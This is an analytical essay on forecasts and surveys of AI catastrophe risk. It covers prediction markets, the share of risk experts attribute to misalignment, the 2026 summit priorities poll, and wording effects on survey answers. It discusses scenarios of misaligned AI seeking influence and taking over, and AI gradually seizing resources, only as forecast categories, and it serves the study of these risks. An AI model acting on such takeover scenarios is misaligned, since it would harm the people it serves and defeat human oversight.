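P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

In October 2024, Metaculus listed the two forecasts at 30% and 37%, which multiply to 11.1%. A year later, they were 35% and 25%, which multiply to 8.75%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* multiplies 33% by 40% to get 13.2%.

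Dividing the result by P(catastrophe) returns the second forecast, so that forecast is already the AI share, as the questions define AI failure. A misalignment share needs one more conditional forecast, the probability that misalignment is the cause given an AI catastrophe, and the series has no such question. Its follow-up question asks whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. Metaculus had a median of 57% from 230 people in about late 2024, and a later value, from 309 people, is 30%. Like the XPT's extinction forecasts, these severity forecasts can't stand in for a misalignment share.

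Even the simpler product can go wrong, because different people answer the two questions. Suppose a site has two forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, given a catastrophe | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Pessimist | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Average | 35% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the averages gives 17.5%, while the average of the two people's own estimates is 25%. The product is too low because the person who expects a catastrophe also tends to blame AI. If only the optimist answers the question about a catastrophe and only the pessimist answers the one about its cause, the product is 8%, which matches neither person's estimate. Similar numbers of people answered each Ragnarök question, but they may not be the same people.

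Combining a forecast from an old web page with one from a current page can also create an apparent rise or fall of several percentage points that never happened. Multiplying the August 2025 forecast of a catastrophe, 35%, by the 37% from October 2024 gives 13%, while multiplying it by the 25% from October 2025 gives 8.75%.

The answers about causes aren't very consistent either. At one point the medians for seven possible causes added up to 132%. More than one catastrophe could happen this century, which might explain a little of the excess, but scaling all seven down to total 100% would reduce AI's share by about a quarter.

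Longer chains of questions do worse. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, a user called jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts to defend the idea that AI could cause extinction within the decade:

1. Weak artificial general intelligence exists by the beginning of 2027 (50%).
2. Superintelligence follows within three years (48%).
3. The transition to a world with superintelligence goes badly (50%).
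4. An AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people (75%).
5. Humanity dies out after a fall that large (40%).

The product is 3.6%. At the time, Metaculus' direct forecast of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 1.4%. The chain therefore implied more risk within a few years than the direct forecast did for the rest of the century. Jack thought the true product was higher than 3.6% because the steps are correlated, but he acknowledged that a transition can go badly without being the kind of catastrophe in step 4. The direct forecast has stayed low, at 1% in late 2025 on the Metaculus question that jzima (2017) wrote.

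*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is a narrower Metaculus question. It counts any event that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the preceding year, so misuse can qualify. The median among 44 forecasters was 1%, but the mean was 19.1%, so a few people must have been close to certain of extinction. In October 2025 the median was 2% among 76 people, but a one-point rise in a group this small and divided is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

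### Manifold's markets on extinction and its causes

The price of Manifold's market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" rose by only one or two points between about early 2025 and June 2026. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports prices of 12% to 13% in about early 2025 for AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. In June 2026 the 2100 market was at 14%, with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. Prices from two dates can't rule out a larger swing in between.

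Its title covers an AI that acts on its own, but doesn't make clear whether a person using AI to kill everyone would count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, raised a similar question under a Manifold market on AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030. He wrote that the most likely way to reach that number was somebody using AI to build a pandemic, and asked whether that would "even count."

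Other markets treat misuse in different ways.

| Market | Operative wording | Does misuse count? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030 | "directly attributable to AI" | yes | 32%, about early 2025 |
| A million deaths caused by a rogue AI | actions "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators" | no | 22% for "never", June 2025 and February 2026 |
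| Main cause of a disaster involving AGI | the "primary cause", by consensus of authoritative sources | as a separate option | 21% misaligned goals, 18% bad actors, undated |
| Which AI future will we get? | "AI causes our extinction or similar" | not specified | 16%, 9% and 30%, undated |

The difference in price between a market that includes misuse and one that excludes it would roughly estimate the risk from misuse only if the markets were otherwise alike. These markets have different deadlines, and only the first of the two on a million deaths counts economic damage.

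Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, the third market in the table, comes closest to measuring the share of risk attributed to misalignment. Its traders put misaligned goals at 21%, use by bad actors at 18% and loss of control at 14%. The other options include environmental harm, job losses and a lack of global coordination. The misalignment share is 21% if it includes only misaligned goals, and 48% if it also includes loss of control, runaway self-improvement, unintended consequences and an AGI that destroys humanity because humans are evil. The market sets no minimum number of deaths for what counts as a disaster. It has 12 traders, so one person could reverse the order of the top two options.

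Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes another market, on how AI would kill everyone if it did. The leading option was AI gradually taking over resources, and an engineered pandemic came second. These are methods that could each have several causes. For example, an AI might take over resources because it has the wrong goals, or because competing companies gradually hand them over through contracts.

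The "AI future" market uses five outcomes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described, ranging from AI having little impact to "Paperclipalypse", in which it wipes us out. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass* (2024) had Paperclipalypse at 16.5% and "AI-Dystopia", in which civilisation continues but AI does great harm, at 24.7%, among 230 people. Paperclipalypse's 40% share of these two bad outcomes can't be read as the share due to misalignment, because misaligned systems could also cause a dystopia and a terrorist's misuse of AI could lead to extinction.

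### Why extinction prices are weak evidence

A trader who buys YES on human extinction can never collect a payout, because the share is worthless if humanity survives and nobody is left to collect if it doesn't. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60% has no financial reason to buy a share at 10%. A NO share pays out in every outcome where its owner is alive, so self-interested traders should push the price of YES towards zero.

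They have little reason to finish the job, though, because the money is tied up for so long. With the price at 14%, a NO share costs 0.86 mana and pays 1 mana in 2100. Over 74 years the return is

(1 ÷ 0.86)^(1/74) − 1 ≈ 0.2% a year

Almost any other use of the mana would be better. Manifold has at times offered interest-free loans on bets, which make it easier to wait for a market to resolve but don't help anyone who buys YES. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a Manifold user of that name concludes that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". That seems right, except that users with more mana have more influence on the price.

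Thin trading makes the prices noisier. In Manifold's *Which AI future will we get*, Paperclipalypse fell from 16% to 9% as the number of traders grew from 51 to 55, then rose to 30% as it reached 69. Thin trading can also leave prices unchanged. In the market on deaths from a rogue AI, all eight prices were the same in June 2025 and February 2026, with the same eight traders, which is a sign of neglect rather than stable opinion.

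Traders also have to guess how the market's creator will rule. Somebody resolved the market on the cause of an AGI disaster although no disaster had happened, and moderators reopened it after a complaint. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (DismalScientist, 2024) was a market on the next AI Impacts survey, but traders disagreed over whether "next" meant the 2023 or the 2024 round. One trader bet on NO partly because the 2023 median was exactly 5% and the market needed more than 5%. DismalScientist later chose the 2024 round. The price of 69% in May 2026 was a forecast of the survey result, not a probability of extinction.

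Using dollars instead of mana would not fix the payout problem and might not remove the noise. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) recalls that the chance of a Trump landslide was still about 9% on PredictIt, a real-money market, long after the media had called the 2020 election for Biden. That happened even though traders were alive to collect their winnings and didn't have to wait until 2100.

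### Ways around the payout problem

Yudkowsky designed a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 that closes before the answer is known. It resolves as "not applicable" in 2027, and traders keep any profit they have made from price changes. Someone who expects others to become more worried can buy YES now and sell at a higher price before any catastrophe. In about early 2025 this market stood at 13%, while Martin Randall's conventional market on the same outcome stood at 5%. The difference may show how far the incentives in a conventional market lower the price. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* offers another explanation, that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market. His design also rewards people for predicting other traders' opinions, much as reciprocal scoring did in the XPT, and never for predicting the outcome itself.

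Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* instead relies on hindsight. In 2100, its creator is supposed to ask experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or worse, before 2075. The 17 traders expected an answer of 38%. Traders on either side can collect winnings, but not until 2100, and Randall has asked what happens if the creator is dead by then.

Nobody bets on Metaculus, so no capital is tied up, but forecasters still won't receive a score after extinction. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a commenter, Linch, who lists this lack of incentive among the reasons to distrust the site's extinction forecasts and recalls people joking about answering low because of it. However, hardly anyone expects to care about Metaculus points in 2100, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh them. At best, that makes the forecasts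 sincere without making them well informed.

The most promising alternative is to forecast smaller events that will be settled soon. Scrooge McDuck made a set of markets on how many people an AI disaster will kill before 2029, on the theory that disasters of many kinds follow a regular pattern in which large ones are much rarer than small ones. If so, prices for small disasters would help estimate the chance of large ones. Deaths count only if the AI acts maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and harm done on an authorised person's orders doesn't count, so the markets exclude most misuse. They have attracted few traders, and the prices weren't coherent, since the price for at least 10,000 deaths was 56%, above the 55% for at least 1,000.

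McCaslin and colleagues also selected questions for their relevance to AI extinction. Some are on Metaculus, but few people had answered them by early 2025. Even good short-range questions may not settle much, since sceptics and concerned experts found in 2023 that such questions left most of their disagreement about 2100 in place (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

Smaller disasters are also more useful for estimating the misalignment share, because investigators would survive to establish the cause. Metaculus already has two questions on AI malfunctions before 2032, which require a system to behave unexpectedly and exclude both human orders and negligent supervision. In about early 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or costs $1 billion, and 25% to one that kills 1,000 or costs $200 billion. Asking the same forecasters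 about deliberate misuse, with the same thresholds, would show whether they think malfunction or misuse is more likely, and anyone could check the forecasts by 2032.

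## Did AI safety specialists change how they rank misalignment?

AI safety specialists attributed only about half of the danger from AI to misalignment in August 2020, two years before the period when commentators say worry about it declined. That figure is a true misalignment share, calculated from each person's own answers, but no later survey seems to have repeated the question. In a February 2026 poll about where effort should go, people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival wanted much more work on preventing people from seizing power with AI, and leaned very slightly towards less work on misaligned AI. Someone can hold both preferences and still think misaligned AI is the bigger threat.

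### The misalignment share in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 people working on AI safety or governance, mostly at leading organisations in the field, to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. Seventy-five replied. The survey defined an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, so a disaster that nearly everyone survives can count.

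The probability a respondent gave to the misalignment scenarios is itself a misalignment share, so there is no need to combine answers from different people or questions.

| Scenario | What happens | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and the systems later take it from humans | 16% |
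| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | 18% |
| War | AI developments worsen a war between humans | 15% to 18% |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | 15% to 18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The name "Superintelligence" comes from a book by Nick Bostrom, and the next two scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. All three involve misaligned AI. Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for these three scenarios, and the median total was 50%.

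Adding the published medians would have given a much lower figure, at most 37.5%, because the median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The medians don't have to add up to the median total, as with the separate risks in the XPT.

A later breakdown of the same answers, based on means, gives 49% for misaligned AI, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for other scenarios. The separate means in the table add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because Clarke and colleagues told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Each mean may therefore come from a different set of people.

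### How firm is the 50%?

Some respondents who chose "other" described variations on the misalignment scenarios, so the share attributed to misalignment depends on how "other" answers are counted. Counting all of them as misalignment raises the mean share from 49% to 74%. Excluding them gives 49 ÷ (49 + 26), or about 65%.

Excluding the scenario about easy-to-measure goals could instead lower the mean share to about 32%. Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime, and the system makes crimes harder to report. It has pursued the goal it was given, but not the one the city intended. Christiano's essay describes this happening across society, with companies and governments under pressure to keep using such systems because their rivals do. A strict classification might count that as structural risk rather than misalignment.

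The denominator is also unusually broad, because Clarke and colleagues counted every existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer, and guessed that few participants had thought of them. Any who did would have given misalignment a lower share than if they had considered only disasters in which AI played an active part.

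Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. On "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

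Respondents disagreed so much that a repeat of the survey would detect only a fairly large shift. If their totals for misaligned AI had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the difference between the averages of two separate groups of 75 would have a standard error of roughly 4 points, so a fall in the average share from 49% to 43% could easily be due to chance. Asking the same 75 people again would be a better test.

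### An earlier move away from "Superintelligence"

Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. They had done so by August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so obedient chatbots can't explain the change.

The 69% doesn't show that the misalignment share had fallen, though. "Superintelligence" is only one kind of misalignment, and researchers may have moved some of its probability to Christiano's scenarios, which also involve misaligned AI. Clarke and colleagues note that almost all the alternatives became prominent only in the four years before they published. Someone who joined the field in 2015 may have given "Superintelligence" a high probability because it was the only detailed story available. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that some people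 may have come to expect another disaster to happen first, without finding the original scenario any less plausible. Respondents also had to remember their earlier views, which people often do badly.

### Bensinger's survey on misalignment alone

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked a similar group how likely misalignment was to ruin the future. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied.

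Both questions asked for the probability that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been. In one, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the median answer was 20% (mean 30%). In the other, the cause was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which is close to the definition of misalignment, and the median answer was 30% (mean 40%).

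Bensinger didn't ask about AI risk as a whole, so misalignment's share can't be calculated from his survey. Clarke and colleagues asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, but their respondents' median of 10% and mean of 23% are lower than Bensinger's figures for misalignment alone.

The two surveys were only nine months apart and drew on some of the same organisations, so a real change of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. The mix of people explains some of it. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The five MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% for misalignment. Without them, the mean in Bensinger's survey would be about 35%, and among those who named another employer it was 28%. That is still higher than the other survey's figure for all AI causes, so differences in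 the questions or the remaining respondents must matter too.

In older surveys, too, estimates varied with who answered. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the survey by Clarke and colleagues, reports that Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

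In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021, 19 respondents from those organisations were people he counted as safety or strategy researchers, and 11 of them (58%) gave it more than a 10% chance. He thought the difference partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also that his original guess might have been wrong. Without a survey from 2017, we can't tell how much the field's views changed.

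### Surveys from 2022 to 2025

Several groups surveyed AI safety specialists and the communities around them in the following years, but mostly about other topics. In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run effective altruism projects, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. It covered the field's shortages of talent, its infrastructure needs and how it should relate to effective altruism. A companion survey asked people invited to the forum how to divide resources among causes. Their answers may indicate how much they care about AI, but not which AI danger they fear most.

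In spring 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and, separately, the wider effective altruism community. About 375 people took part (Berg, 2024, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). Even if the surveys had asked about sources of risk, they would need a second round to show a trend.

LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, has surveyed its readers since 2009, but its respondents change a lot, which makes trends hard to identify. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 replies in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022, and only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents had taken an earlier LessWrong survey. Even a question repeated word for word would therefore have gone mostly to different people. One question in a later census asks for the chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more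 than 90% of people, which measures total risk without separating it by cause. LessWrong readers also aren't necessarily specialists.

Interviews come closer to comparing dangers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean found more opposition to such views than he had expected.

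McLean compared his interviews with his own expectations, not with earlier interviews, so the dissent he found may not mean that specialists gave misalignment less weight by 2024. Specialists surveyed in August 2020 already gave about half the probability to something other than the three misalignment scenarios, so he would probably have found plenty of dissent then too.

### The 2026 summit survey

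In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders working to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

The respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Many respondents presumably chose to work on existential risk because they already thought the danger was high.

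The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% is not an estimate of total AI risk, let alone of risk from misalignment. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One excluded any future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

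The organisers then asked whether "the community tackling x-risks" (existential risks) should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin", meaning the next bit of money or effort, given what people already spend. The answer scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

The highest mean score, +0.78, went to AI-enabled human takeover, a form of misuse in which people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", meaning how to make the long-term future go well, scored +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

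The negative sign means little by itself. The mean was −0.14, and it would have been close to zero if eight of the 59 people had each answered one step higher. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the mean would be 0.13, almost as large as the score. But the gap of 0.92 between misaligned takeover and human takeover is far too large to explain by sampling error.

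Respondents' views on misalignment depended on when they expected AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover. Those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer, and their answers account for almost all of the negative average. They may think there is still time to solve alignment, or that future AI systems will do much of the alignment work. If so, the average score for misalignment could rise at the next summit because people expect AGI sooner, even if they think it no more likely to be misaligned.

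People who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### Why a spending preference is not a probability

Effective altruists commonly judge a problem by how important it is, how much progress extra work can make (tractability), and how little work others are already doing (neglectedness). As a rough rule:

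value of the next unit of effort ≈ probability of the disaster × tractability ÷ effort already spent

Dividing by effort already spent accounts for diminishing returns, since the first researchers in a field usually find easier problems than later ones do. Suppose a respondent thinks the two disasters would be equally bad and the two problems equally tractable, and also believes the following:

| | Misaligned takeover | Human takeover |
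|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 5% |
| Effort already spent | 90 units | 5 units |
| Relative value of the next unit | 15 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.17 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

This respondent thinks misaligned takeover is three times as likely as human takeover, but would achieve six times as much with the next unit of effort by working on human takeover instead of misaligned takeover. If these are the only AI risks, the respondent attributes 75% of AI risk to misalignment.

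Suppose alarming incidents double the respondent's estimate for misaligned takeover to 30%. The misalignment share rises to about 86%, but the next unit of effort on misaligned takeover is worth only 0.33, so the respondent still prioritizes human takeover. The preference can reverse without any change in belief. If the original estimates stay the same and effort on human takeover grows from 5 units to 50, the next unit spent there is worth only 0.1, so it is better spent on misaligned takeover.

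Some summit respondents said they had answered this way. One considered all the issues extremely important and scored them mostly by how neglected they seemed. Another wanted less of the community's effort to go into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. Someone who wanted more work on human takeover made a point about tractability, that politicians and the public might find that threat easier to understand.

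A separate survey of 53 specialists on research priorities found a similar gap between importance and spending. Respondents rated work on AI-specific cybersecurity and infrastructure as critical, but did not think small grants could do much about it. The resulting recommendation was to start with smaller projects, such as independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and to put more than $10 million into security later.

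Only 15% of the summit respondents included technical AI safety research when they could choose up to three sub-fields that deserved significantly more resources. It came tenth of 14, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. The same caution applies here, since people may favour those sub-fields because they fear misaligned AI and see no technical solution arriving in time. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development, and would have given it "much more".

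Inferring research priorities from probabilities is also risky. In a discussion below the survey by Clarke and colleagues, Maxime Riché said that the scenario estimates, taken at face value, implied that work on cooperation was only half as valuable as work on the hardest version of alignment. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such conclusions, partly because one kind of work can reduce several risks. For example, better cooperation between rivals could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

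Beliefs about the danger may still have influenced the summit scores. According to the organisers' summary of memos written for the event, attendees broadly agreed that the risks from aligned AI, such as the concentration of power, could be as important as misalignment. Some also thought that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others considered current models meaningfully misaligned. The more optimistic view fits the idea that better-behaved models made misalignment seem less likely. But the summary doesn't give the number of people who held each view, and the belief that other risks matter as much would not have been new, since specialists were already splitting the probability roughly in half in 2020.

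### Objections to the summit survey

Readers of the published results raised several objections, and the organisers accepted some of them. One critic said the event selected people who already shared an outlook common in effective altruism circles, and that they represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that this was a fair description of the group for an event on existential risk.

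Another reader named five groups with different outlooks, including people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The mix of attendees may have lowered the score for misalignment. MIRI's staff gave by far the highest estimates in Bensinger's survey, so a summit with more people who think like them would probably have wanted more work on misaligned AI. More academic researchers, however, might have lowered the score.

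The same critic thought the organisers had partly created the result. Before the event, the organisers had recommended memos by prominent people that called for more attention to human takeover, and the critic thought that asking attendees for their priorities after telling them to read these created an echo chamber. The organiser conceded that some popular memos and talks emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and some of the organisers' original choices were less popular. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, but did not have complete data to confirm it. Comparing early answers with late ones would help settle this, since any effect of the memos should be much weaker among people who answered early.

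The critic's remaining objection was that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. Two people who both rank human takeover one step above misaligned takeover could therefore give different answers. The one who imagined a growing budget could answer +2 for human takeover and +1 for misaligned takeover, while the one who assumed a fixed budget could answer +1 and 0. This ambiguity makes it hard to say whether respondents wanted to cut work on misalignment at all, but it weakens the finding that they preferred to put additional effort into human takeover much less.

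## How much can question wording and answer format move the numbers?

The way researchers ask about AI risk can change the answers far more than opinion seems to have changed in any year since 2022. In the most extreme case, college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the answer format. Most effects are much smaller, but adding a clause to a familiar question, or replacing a list of options with a blank box, can still shift the answers by as much as the swings commentators have reported.

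### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

Karger and colleagues found a nearly million-fold difference between two answer formats in a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. Some college graduates gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, while others gave it as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, with example odds of rare events to guide them. According to Grace and colleagues, the answers given as odds were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. A full six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn an answer of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

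Either the odds or the examples could be responsible. A percentage scale may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. The examples show people how small a probability can be. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more, and one suggested a test. One group would see percentages for rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another would see odds for common ones, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If the examples matter more, the first group should give much lower answers.

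It is uncertain how far this applies to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most of its experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The tournament results partly support this. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes was 0.0043%, so they were willing to give very low probabilities. But another reader pointed out that a weaker effect could still be enormous, since a thousandfold drop would turn 5% into 0.005%.

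Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might exist to some degree among AI researchers, though quantitative training might reduce it. They think the numbers are unlikely to collapse, since the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher ones, but repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be a better check. The institute's employee said that there had been very little research on forecasting low probabilities, and that the institute had started a project to address this.

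A change of format would not change the misalignment share if it scaled the misalignment risk and the total risk by the same factor, because 4% out of 8% and 4 in a million out of 8 in a million are both 50%. But rounding can change the share. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 0.01% from misalignment and 0.09% from everything else, which makes the misalignment share 10%. If they think 1% is the smallest sensible answer and give it for both, the share calculated from their answers is 50%.

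### Tasks and occupations

According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, but an even chance of "full automation of labour" only by 2098. The 56-year gap is strange because the two events are almost the same. HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour requires the same for every occupation. An occupation is a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

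| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further off. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't.

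Other respondents may have imagined employers actually replacing all their staff, even though both of AI Impacts' definitions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". At least one review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes this mistake, describing full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The answer format made a large difference too. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts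 of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that producing a single date also requires judgements about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The shift still looks real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The forecast for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years. The wording therefore affects the size of the change but not its direction.

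Asking about tasks rather than occupations could also affect forecasts of risk. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has to consider 58 years of very powerful AI if they expect it to arrive in 2042, but only two if they expect it in 2098.

### The biggest worry and the probability of extinction

AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, but O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked an open-ended question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026): "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6% of answers, while alignment and control accounted for 4.0% and existential risk for 3.4%. The paper appeared in March 2026, but people answered in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face hack.

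The 3.4% is the share of people who named a particular worry, while AI Impacts' median of 5% or 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment is a probability, so the first does not refute the second. If 100 researchers all put the probability of extinction at 10% but worried most about deepfakes, the median would be 10% and nobody would name existential risk.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Many of them might also have given disaster a 5% chance if asked.

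O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also included a list of possible harms, so the two formats can be compared within one sample. Using people's data without consent was among the three harms that researchers selected most often from the list, but in the open question only 4.0% of answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data. Researchers could select several harms from the list but had to name a single worry in the open question, which probably explains much of the difference. Seeing a harm on a list also makes it easier to think of.

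This matters for the 2026 poll in which, according to Playtech, 20.4% of researchers chose misalignment as the biggest risk. Set beside the 4.0% for alignment and control in 2024, it looks like a fivefold rise. But the respondents in 2026 chose from a short list of broad dangers, while the 2024 answers were spread over 51 categories, including hype and poor performance. A rough adjustment is to keep only the 2024 categories that fit the later options:

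- misalignment: alignment and control, and existential risk (7.4% together)
- misuse: malicious use, misuse and misinformation (29.3%)
- structural risk: jobs, inequality and concentrated power (14.8%)

Misalignment then accounts for 7.4 ÷ 51.5, or about 14%. Since the 2026 poll had only 103 respondents, chance could explain the difference between 14% and 20%. The adjustment removes most of the apparent rise, though it depends on which categories are included, and some answers may be counted twice.

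O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats AI researchers as experts who can predict the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves no room for people who think about AI's dangers in other terms. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable, but argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that even rough guesses disprove the claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction.

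AI Impacts, in turn, criticises how O'Donovan and colleagues found and kept their respondents. It puts their response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and says they reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, about 5.3% finished and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. AI Impacts also complained that they left out a fifth of the completed surveys and had not made clear how they chose whom to invite. The 2026 paper answers much of that complaint. It says they kept only respondents who had ticked a consent form, and drew names at random from the bylines of 43,325 articles on a preprint site.

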